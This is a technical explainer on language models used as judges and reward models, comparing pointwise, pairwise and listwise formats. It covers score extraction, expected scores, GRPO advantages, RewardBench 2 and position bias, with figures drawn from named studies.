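# Language models as judges and reward models: pointwise rating, pairwise ranking, listwise ranking and their weaknesses

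## The judge, the reward and the three formats

In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM) evaluates text. It receives an instruction, one or more answers to that instruction and some criteria, and it returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice between candidates or a full ranking. Developers use these verdicts to compare chatbots. They also use them as rewards, which are signals for choosing which of several answers a user gets or for guiding a model's training.

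Language models were first used as judges as a cheaper substitute for human raters. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but an essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, and older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a text with a reference answer, work badly on open questions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues with introducing the use of language models for this work in 2022. To train a chat assistant, Bai's team combined human labels for helpfulness with a language model's labels for harmlessness. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" came a year later from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tried GPT-4 and two other chat models in its place. Zheng's team were hopeful because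 such models had often already been trained on human preferences, and they found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. By 2026, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) described judging by language models as the dominant way to obtain a reward.

### Policy, judge and reward

Let x be an instruction and y an answer to it. The model that produces y is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks the next action. A language model's actions are the words it writes. A judge is a language model that evaluates a policy's output, and it may be a different model or the policy itself. A reward is the resulting measure of quality, and any model that supplies one is a reward model, so a judge is one kind of reward model.

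Suppose a user writes "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue", and the policy produces four answers. Answer A correctly explains, in two sentences, that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B explains the same thing in seven sentences. Answer C is also two sentences long, but says the sky is blue because it reflects the oceans. Answer D is a pleasant paragraph about red sunsets.

Most readers would put A first and D last. B and C are harder to rank, because B ignores the length limit and C gets the physics wrong. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they built *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models. They could not say in advance whether a good answer that misses a constraint should beat a poor answer that meets it, so for prompts with such constraints they took all the answers from a single model, which keeps general quality roughly steady. We assume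 here that the user cares more about the physics, so the right order is A, B, C, D.

### Three kinds of reward model

People use "reward model" loosely for three different things. A trained scalar reward model is a language model that outputs one number instead of words, so its score comes with no explanation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a single linear layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the answer into a score. The training data are preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected.

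Training of this kind rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one answer wins:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1 / [1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))], so the probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is 0.73, and it would be the same for scores of 102 and 101. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction and 1.31 for the same gap in the wrong direction. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this objective constrains only relative differences. A score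 of 2 on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good.

Human raters often order more than two answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine). Lambert explains that these pairs overlap heavily, so shuffling them into the training data as if they were independent makes the reward model overfit. The developers therefore averaged them within each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model instead uses the whole ranking at once. It treats an ordering of four answers as a series of choices, first the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. The probability of the ordering is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If answers A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the order A, B, C, D has a probability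 of 0.31. For two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

A prompted judge needs none of this training. It is a general-purpose chat model that takes its criteria from the prompt, so anyone can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the preference data fix the criteria of a trained scalar model instead.

Developers can also train a language model specifically to judge, usually by having it write a critique before its verdict. The common name for this is "generative reward model", but people use the term inconsistently. Liu and colleagues also apply it to ordinary prompted judges, and Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms. Readers therefore need to check whether a model described this way was trained to judge.

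A prompted judge can also label the training data for a scalar reward model. Malik and colleagues trained their scalar reward models on several datasets, including one of about 270,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4o acting as a prompted judge. The scalar models could therefore have learned GPT-4o's systematic errors.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Wang and colleagues define two functions that a reward model can provide. One takes an instruction and a single answer and returns a number, r(x, y). The other takes an instruction and a set of answers, y₁ to yₙ, and returns a permutation, which is the list of answers from best to worst. For the blue-sky prompt, the correct permutation is A, B, C, D.

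A language model can judge answers in three formats. In pointwise rating, the prompt contains the instruction and one answer, and the judge returns an absolute score, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise ranking, the prompt contains two answers and the judge picks the better one, though some versions allow a tie. Ranking four answers this way requires combining multiple comparisons, by counting wins or running a tournament. In listwise ranking, the prompt contains all the candidates, and the judge orders them or names the best.

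| Format | Answers in the prompt | What the judge returns | Calls to cover A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | One | An absolute score | 4 |
| Pairwise ranking | Two | The better of the two | 6, one for each pair |
| Listwise ranking | All | An order, or the best answer | 1 |

*EvoRS* (2026) classes a judge that receives all four answers and returns only the winner, such as "A", as a "top-1 special case" of listwise evaluation. This classification is sensible because the judge sees every candidate, as it would when producing a full ranking, and has the same opportunities for error. Its output does carry less information, since it is one of four possible replies, while a full ranking is one of 24.

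A reference solution can make pointwise rating look like pairwise ranking, because the prompt then contains two texts. A mathematics grader, for example, may give the judge a student's proof and a reference proof, but the judge scores only the student's proof and uses the reference to inform that score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats scoring one solution against a reference as pointwise, and Liu and colleagues describe the reference as optional context for the reward model. Zheng and colleagues list "reference-guided grading" as a separate variation alongside pairwise comparison and single-answer grading, though they add that the variations can be combined. The first two treatments fit the definitions better than a separate category does, since a pairwise comparison also remains pairwise when a reference is added.

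A judge that rates A, B, C and D in four separate calls is doing pointwise rating, even if a program then sorts the scores into a ranking of the whole list. *JudgeStealer* describes sorted rewards as producing "listwise rankings", but the label should follow the judge's prompt when the aim is to understand errors. Each call contains only one candidate, so B's score cannot depend on its position among the candidates. The sorted scores also cannot form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, as pairwise verdicts can.

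### Numbers and orders

A scalar reward is a single number assigned to one answer, while an ordinal reward gives only the order of the answers. Suppose a pointwise judge rates the four blue-sky answers 8, 6, 5 and 1. Sorting these ratings gives the order A, B, C, D. The ratings also show that B and C are close together and D is far behind, but the order alone doesn't include these gaps, so the ratings can't be recovered from it.

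A judge's score of 8 is higher than a 6, but the step from 6 to 8 does not necessarily cover as much quality as the step from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues mention "a discrete ordinal rating" as one form that a judge's output may take. How much unequal steps matter depends on how the reward is used next.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers, the reward model evaluates them, and the user receives the one it places first. The policy itself does not change. With the ratings above and N = 4, the user gets A, and would still get A if the judge had swapped C and D or compressed all its ratings into the range from 4 to 6. Best-of-N depends only on which answer is placed first, so a ranking works as well as numerical ratings.

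A developer can also build preference pairs from a ranking by taking a highly ranked answer as chosen and a lower one as rejected, say A over D. After collecting thousands of such pairs, they can train a new scalar reward model by the Bradley–Terry method, or train the policy directly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Order is again enough, but the lower places now matter because they determine which answers the policy learns to avoid.

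Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does use the numbers. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it works on one prompt at a time. The policy samples a group of answers (64 per question in that work, eight in the experiments of Wang and colleagues). A reward model scores each one. The algorithm then computes for every answer an advantage, a measure of how far it stands above or below its own group:

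advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the answer receives that same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, while limiting how far the policy moves in one step.

Ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 1 have a mean of 5. Their squared deviations are 9, 1, 0 and 16, which average 6.5, so the standard deviation is 2.55. The table compares the resulting advantages with those a developer would get by knowing only the order and assigning 4, 3, 2 and 1 points by rank.

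| Answer | Rating | Advantage from the rating | Points by rank | Advantage from the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.18 | 4 | +1.34 |
| B | 6 | +0.39 | 3 | +0.45 |
| C | 5 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −1.57 | 1 | −1.34 |

The two columns agree about A, B and D but differ on C, which training leaves alone in one case and discourages in the other. The developer made up the distances between ranks, but GRPO treats them the same way as measured ones. This issue did not arise in the GRPO runs of Wang and colleagues. They compared their own reward method, which gives each answer its own number, with a judge using only pointwise rating, because they considered no other format applicable in that setting.

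Because of the division, doubling every rating leaves all the advantages unchanged, as does adding three points to each, so a generous judge and a severe one can train a policy identically. GRPO also cannot distinguish a group of four good answers from a group of four bad ones with the same spread. The division also magnifies small differences. If a judge rates three answers 7 and the fourth 8, the standard deviation is only 0.43 and the fourth answer's advantage is 1.73, more than A earned in the table for a lead of two points. If that one-point difference is noise, the policy still learns from it at full strength.

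If all four ratings are equal, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens when an automatic checker simply marks each answer correct or incorrect. On a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. Of two later variants of the method, Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and DAPO discards groups where it is zero, but neither can distinguish between answers that the judge rated equally.

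### A test with known answers

Checking a judge's accuracy requires prompts whose correct answers are already known. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to provide them, and much of the evidence on small judges comes from it. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. In all but one domain, each prompt comes with four answers, exactly one of which is correct, and a reward model passes if it ranks that answer first. Guessing scores 25%. Many earlier tests offered two answers, so guessing scored 50% and weak models were harder to identify.

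The prompts fall into six domains. Focus (495 prompts) tests whether the reward model recognises an answer that stays on the user's question. In Factuality (475), the three wrong answers contain factual errors, some of them subtle. Safety (450) mostly concerns requests that a model should refuse. Math has 183 prompts. Precise Instruction Following has 160, each with an added constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". Ties (102) consists of questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and has its own scoring rule. About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that had not appeared in earlier tests. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

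Scores on the small domains are noisy. With 160 prompts, random guessing would score between about 18% and 32% in 95% of cases, so a score of 28% on Precise Instruction Following does not show that a judge can do the task.

The quality of the answer key varies too. Programs checked the constraints in Precise Instruction Following, and the researchers verified every Math item by hand. For Factuality, they used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed, and spot-checked the rest. The key for that quarter of the benchmark therefore consists of labels that two model judges agreed on, and another judge that makes the same mistakes may score higher than it should.

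Malik and colleagues tested prompted judges with both listwise and pointwise formats. In the listwise test, the judge had all four answers in its prompt and picked the best. In the pointwise test, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. They published the higher result for each model, so a judge's place in their table may reflect either format. The benchmark's standard procedure includes no pairwise comparison.

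The RewardBench 2 score is a better guide to how well a reward model selects answers than to how well it trains a policy. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 sampled answers on a range of other tasks, and average performance correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm than GRPO. Reward models built from the same family as the policy and trained on similar prompts produced policies of similar quality, even though their scores ranged from about 50 to 68. Several higher-scoring reward models from a different family produced worse policies.

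## Pointwise rating

In pointwise rating, the judge receives and scores one answer at a time, so answers can be compared only by their scores. How well the scores separate a good answer from a slightly worse one depends on the scale in the prompt and on how a program converts the judge's output into a score.

### From prompt to score

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical pointwise prompt. Its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge must give a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5 in square brackets.

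A program must then find the score in the reply, which can contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes a program that looks for the label "Score:" and takes the digit after it. If the label is missing, it looks for a digit shortly after "score" or "rating", and failing that, it takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the reply. A manual check of 300 replies found no errors.

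The written score leaves out part of what the judge has computed. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and at the position of the score some of those tokens are possible scores. *TrustJudge* includes the numbers for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The judge gave 3 a probability of 0.62 and 4 a probability of 0.38, with almost nothing on the other scores. A program that takes the most likely score records a 3. A program that takes the expected score multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

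expected score = sum over all scores s of s × p(s)

For the blog post, this gives 3.38. The extra detail matters when two answers are close. Suppose a judge that cares little about length rates answers A and B about the blue sky, with these probabilities:

| Answer | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.8 |

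A and B have the same most likely score, although the judge gives 9 a higher probability than 7 for A, and the reverse for B. A therefore has the higher expected score. If the judge samples one score for each answer, A wins 45% of the time, B wins 13%, and they tie 42%.

The probabilities of the permitted scores rarely add up to exactly 1, because the model also gives some probability to words and punctuation. Suppose 4 has a probability of 0.5, 5 has 0.4 and other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 4.0, the same as if 4 had a probability of 1. Dividing by 0.9, the total probability of the two scores, corrects this to 4.44. *TrustJudge* includes such a correction and criticises G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, for lacking one.

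Some commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The program in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* gives any missing score a probability of 0.00001, which does little harm on a 5-point scale, but on a 100-point scale at least 80 scores will be missing. Some models also split a number such as 87 into two tokens, so the probabilities at one position cover only its first digit.

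The scale can also have two points. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a yes-or-no verdict on correctness and scores each answer by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Two answers scored 0.93 and 0.71 would probably both get a written "yes", so the written verdicts lose most of the information about which answer is better.

### Coarse scores and ties

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how often written scores tie. For each of 5,000 prompts, 12 judges rated two answers separately, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. On a 5-point scale, the two answers tied in 42% to 69% of cases, depending on the judge.

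Much of this happens because the judges score generously. On a 10-point scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but two of the larger judges also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Some judges use more of the scale than others. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models spread their scores across a 10-point scale, while two Qwen3 models bunched theirs near 10. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same problem on a 5-point scale, where one judge may use all five scores and another only 3, 4 and 5.

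Malik and colleagues saw many ties in RewardBench 2, where judges often gave several of the four candidates the same rating from 1 to 10. A judge gets a full point if it rates the correct answer above all the others, 0.5 if that answer ties for first with one other, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. Choosing randomly among the tied answers would give the same score on average. A judge that rates every answer 8 therefore scores 25%. Wang, Brahman and colleagues counted ties as errors when they tested small judges, so the same judge would score zero under their rule.

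Ties also reduce a policy's training signal. If a judge rates four answers 8, 8, 7 and 9, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives them advantages of 0, 0, −1.41 and +1.41. Training neither encourages nor discourages the first two answers, even if one is clearly better than the other. If the judge rated all four answers 8, they would provide no training signal.

Expected scores would restore a training signal when the most likely scores tie. Four answers with a most likely score of 8 might have expected scores of 8.2, 7.8, 8.1 and 7.9, which give advantages of +1.26, −1.26, +0.63 and −0.63. The largest of these are almost as large as the largest from scores of 8, 8, 7 and 9, although the expected scores are less than a quarter as spread out. If the small differences are noise, the ties would have been better for training.

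### Scores that drift

A typical prompt does not define what level of quality a score of 8 represents. The same answer can therefore get different scores from different judges, a new version of the same judge, a reworded prompt or a second run.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed its hypotheses before data collection and compared 12 judges on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. The harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average. All 12 had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so checking only the correlation would have missed this difference. On essays in English, the averages of 11 judges covered 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. A range naturally widens with more raters, but on a like-for-like measure the judges' spread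 was still 8 to 15 times as large.

Sunkavalli also tested five changes of model version, and all five shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. Four of the five changed the judge's agreement with the human scores too. A developer therefore can't assume that upgrading the judge shifts every score by the same amount.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how prompt wording affects the ratings of 25 judges. Each judge rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. It also received each prompt a second time unchanged, because a judge's rating can vary even when the prompt is identical. Claude Haiku repeated its rating for 99.8% of the summaries when the prompt stayed the same, but for only 79.2% when the wording changed. Across the judges that were consistent enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement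 by an average of 18 percentage points.

The loss was about 6 points when the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on factual accuracy, and 3 to 5 points in two tasks where they chose between two texts. Five options leave more room for disagreement than two, but the rating task still had the largest loss after the researchers reduced its scale to two values. Each task used different texts, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

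Ratings vary randomly between runs of the same prompt. Girrbach and colleagues ran each rating ten times with moderate sampling randomness and counted how often a score matched the judge's most common score for that answer. The most consistent judges matched it 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Newer models can be just as variable. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' coherence test, GLM-5.2 gave the same rating twice for only 67% of the summaries.

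In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, three rounds of scoring barely changed the models' average results. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because random errors on single answers largely cancel out in an average over a whole dataset. A developer who compares the average scores of two models can therefore ignore much of the variation between rounds, but it still matters for best-of-N, which selects an answer by its individual score.

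A constant offset in a judge's scores is harmless in best-of-N and GRPO as long as the same judge rates all the answers to a prompt. It causes problems when a developer sets a pass mark, changes the judge partway through an experiment or compares scores from two judges.

For comparisons across judges, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. It describes each step up the scale separately:

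odds of score k rather than k − 1 = exp(ability − difficulty − severity − threshold of step k)

In this formula, ability describes the model whose answers are being rated, difficulty describes the test item, and severity describes the judge. If one judge's severity is one unit higher than another's, its odds of giving any score rather than the one just below it are 2.7 times lower. A researcher who fits the formula to several judges' scores can tell whether a high score reflects a good answer or a lenient judge. Each step between scores has its own threshold, so the steps can differ in size.

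Sunkavalli tested a simpler correction, which adjusts a judge's scores to match human scores on a small sample of essays. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error this method can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays a judge wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. The judges still disagreed about individual essays.

### Expected scores

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared a judge's most likely score (the mode) with its expected score (the mean). They tested GPT-4o and three smaller judges on pairs of answers with a known human preference, using a scale from 1 to 9 and giving half credit for ties. The mean was more accurate in 33 of the 40 pointwise cases, and in 92 of all 120 cases, which included pairwise prompts. When the judges gave no written reasoning, using the mean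 raised GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy on the original RewardBench, the two-answer predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score favoured the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Using the expected score should therefore add 22% of 17%, or 3.7 points, close to the observed 4. For Llama, the same calculation predicts about 6.7 of the observed 7.1 points.

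Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting from each expected score a penalty for the probability the judge put on low scores, as a caution against answers it might consider bad. This raised accuracy by about another half a point.

Girrbach and colleagues found that expected scores are more accurate than written scores for most judges but much less accurate for some. Over ten sets of answer pairs rated on a 10-point scale, switching from written to expected scores raised average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. The researchers also ranked the answers of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the results with rankings by GPT-5 Mini. Qwen3's expected scores had a correlation of −0.15 with those rankings, so answers that GPT-5 Mini ranked higher tended slightly to get lower scores from Qwen3.

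Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained to judge, had an accuracy of zero in the same experiment because it did not reply with only a number, as the prompt asked. Wang, Zhang and Choi used their own set-up and got 75.2% on RewardBench from the same model's expected scores. The prompt and the method of reading the score can therefore matter as much as the choice of judge.

Other signals worked where the expected score failed. Asking Qwen3 14B whether an answer is good, and using the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score, gave an average accuracy of 78%. A linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations, did equally well. Developers should check expected scores on answers of known quality before using them as rewards.

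Written reasoning can make the expected score less informative. Before a judge writes anything, its probabilities may reflect doubt about whether an answer contains an error. Once it has written that there is an error, the score follows from that statement and the probabilities no longer reflect the doubt. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing on RewardBench, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the standard deviation of its pointwise scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

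Explanations made the small judges much less accurate. With expected scores, Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.3% accuracy without an explanation and 72.7% with one. GPT-4o lost only 0.6 points, and when the researchers used its most likely score instead, the explanation raised its accuracy by about a point. They tested mostly general chat models and used one prompt that produced brief explanations, so the result may not apply to judges trained to reason at length.

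### Finer scales

A scale with more points lets a judge distinguish more finely between two answers, but the judge may not use the extra points well. Girrbach and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of 5-point and 10-point scales. The table shows results for four of their 12 judges, counting a tie as half correct.

| Judge | Ties, 5 points | Ties, 10 points | Accuracy, 5 points | Accuracy, 10 points |
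|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |

Ties became rarer for all 12 judges, but accuracy improved for only seven. InternLM2.5 broke about half of its ties, but its accuracy did not improve because it favored the worse response as often as the better one. A lower tie rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a judge has improved.

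Wang, Zhang and Choi lengthened the rating scale from 9 points to 99. When they used GPT-4o's most likely score, ties on RewardBench rose from 17% to 20% and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. A plausible explanation is that judges mostly give round numbers such as 80 and 90, which leaves most of the new scores unused. The longer scale helped when the researchers rounded the expected score to a whole number, as GPT-4o's ties fell from 16% to 3% and its accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. It didn't help with the unrounded expected score, which rarely ties anyway.

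*TrustJudge* combines a 100-point scale with expected scores. The method reduces conflicts between a judge's scores and its pairwise verdicts, and the researchers also tested it as a source of training data. Several language models answered 5,000 questions, and the scores determined which answers became the chosen and rejected examples for DPO. The researchers trained two small policies on these examples and measured how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a reference model's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The figures in brackets are win rates corrected for GPT-4o's preference for long answers.

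| Policy | Before DPO | DPO with 5-point scores | DPO with 100-point expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.95% (11.17%) | 20.93% (19.13%) | 24.16% (20.52%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.07% (11.92%) | 15.09% (16.82%) | 18.76% (18.54%) |

The 16.21-point improvement for Llama given in the paper's text is the gain over the model before DPO. The gain over 5-point scoring is 3.23 points for Llama and 3.67 for Qwen, or 1.39 and 1.72 after correcting for length. A win rate of this size on 805 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the corrected gains could be due to chance, although both policies moved in the same direction. The experiment also changed both the scale and the way of reading the score. The results of Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that using the expected score contributed more to the gain than changing the scale.

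### Repeated sampling

When a service does not provide token probabilities, a developer can run the judge several times and average the scores. The average approaches the expected score slowly as the number of runs grows. In the example with A and B, each answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the expected scores differ by 0.4. The judge would need 18 runs per answer before that difference reached twice its standard error, whereas the developer can get the difference from the token probabilities after one run.

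Averaging does make scores more repeatable. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 20 solutions to a spacecraft-routing problem five times each. The reliability of a single score, on a scale where 1 means perfect repeatability, was 0.748, and that of the five-run average was 0.937. A standard formula gives the same result. If r is the reliability of one run, the reliability of an average over k runs is:

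k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r = 0.748 and k = 5, this is 0.937. Each additional run adds less, so another five would raise the figure only to 0.967.

A judge's scores can be repeatable but inaccurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three judges label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. A majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. With random sampling switched off, the judges gave the same label every time but were slightly less accurate than in a single random run. These were yes-or-no labels, so the gain may differ for ratings. In the essay study, Sunkavalli found that averaging made scores stable without making them more accurate. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently scores 100 points too low.

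Averaging scores across runs is more useful when the judge writes an explanation first, because each run can follow a different line of argument. The average restores some of the uncertainty that is lost when the judge relies on a single explanation. DeepSeek's researchers apply this idea by adding up several sampled scores from a judge trained to reason.

### Cost and independence

Pointwise rating takes one call per rating, so rating 16 answers once takes 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A seventeenth answer adds one call instead of 16 new comparisons. Because the judge rates each answer separately, a developer can run the calls at the same time, and the order of the candidates can't affect the scores.

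An absolute score can also show that every candidate is bad. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* points out that a comparison can show that one answer is better than another without showing that both are poor. If every answer scored below a set minimum, a best-of-N system with pointwise scores could sample again instead of returning one. The minimum would have to be set separately for each combination of judge, version and prompt, because scores vary so much between them.

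Pointwise rating can lose its advantage of needing fewer model calls than pairwise ranking if each answer is rated many times. Rating each of 16 answers 18 times takes 288 calls, more than the 240 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

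## Pairwise ranking

A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, so its prompt needs no rating scale, and it doesn't matter whether the judge would rate harshly or give nearly every answer an 8. However, the verdict can change when the two answers swap places, and ranking more than two answers takes several verdicts, which may contradict each other.

### Two answers, one verdict

In the pairwise prompt for TrustJudge, Wang and colleagues give the judge a question and two answers, labeled A and B. They ask for a short explanation followed by A, B, or C for a tie, and they tell the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence the decision.

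In their example, which again uses the Hawaii travel blog, answer A is a string of disconnected remarks and B is a readable post. The judge wrote that B was "much better". At the position of the verdict, it gave B a probability of 0.64, A 0.24 and a tie 0.13. As with written scores, a program that reads only the letter discards these probabilities.

To check whether order influenced the verdict, a developer runs the comparison again with the answers swapped. Suppose the judge sees answer A first and B second, and chooses A. If order didn't affect that choice, the judge should choose A again after the swap, even though A now comes second. If it chooses the first answer again, it has picked A once and B once.

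### Position bias

A judge has position bias when its verdict depends on the order of the answers in a pair or longer list. Zheng and colleagues measured it in 2023 on the 80 open-ended questions of MT-Bench, their test for chatbots. They sampled two answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had three judges compare them in both orders. Because both answers came from the same model, they were usually very similar.

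| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. But a judge that could not tell them apart could have called a tie both times instead of choosing the first answer twice. Claude-v1 favored the first answer partly because of the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, but it then favored the second answer. Adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive.

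Those judges are now obsolete. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 more recent ones in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 16 of them, they counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test whose labels reflect objective correctness. GPT-4's 35% in 2023 is not directly comparable, because the newer study's MT-Bench pairs contained answers from two different chatbots, which usually differed more in quality. The researchers also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

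Harder questions made some judges much less stable. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench. Judges can also be inconsistent on subjective material. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, and swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average and 24% of the time for the most stable judge.

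Norman and colleagues also measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for one position was from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points away, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. Qwen gave almost exactly the same verdicts when it was shown the same prompts again, so repeating a comparison in one order would not have revealed this bias. The distance from 50% can also miss position bias, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many others scores zero, even if swapping the answers changes its verdict on every pair.

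The rate of changed verdicts has a different weakness, because it also includes random variation. A judge that flips a coin will contradict itself half the time without favouring either position. More generally, if a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, it names different winners in the two orders with this probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) applied such a model to four open-weight judges, which named different winners in 55.4% of pairs. Gemma did so in 78.8% of pairs, which is more than coin flips would produce and corresponds to a q of about 0.88. The rates for Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below 50%, so they could come from random variation, mild position bias or both.

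A judge may reverse its verdict because the order of the two candidates changed or because its verdicts vary between identical runs. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, separated these causes by repeating some comparisons with the order swapped and others unchanged. Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% after an identical repeat, so the order caused most of the reversals.

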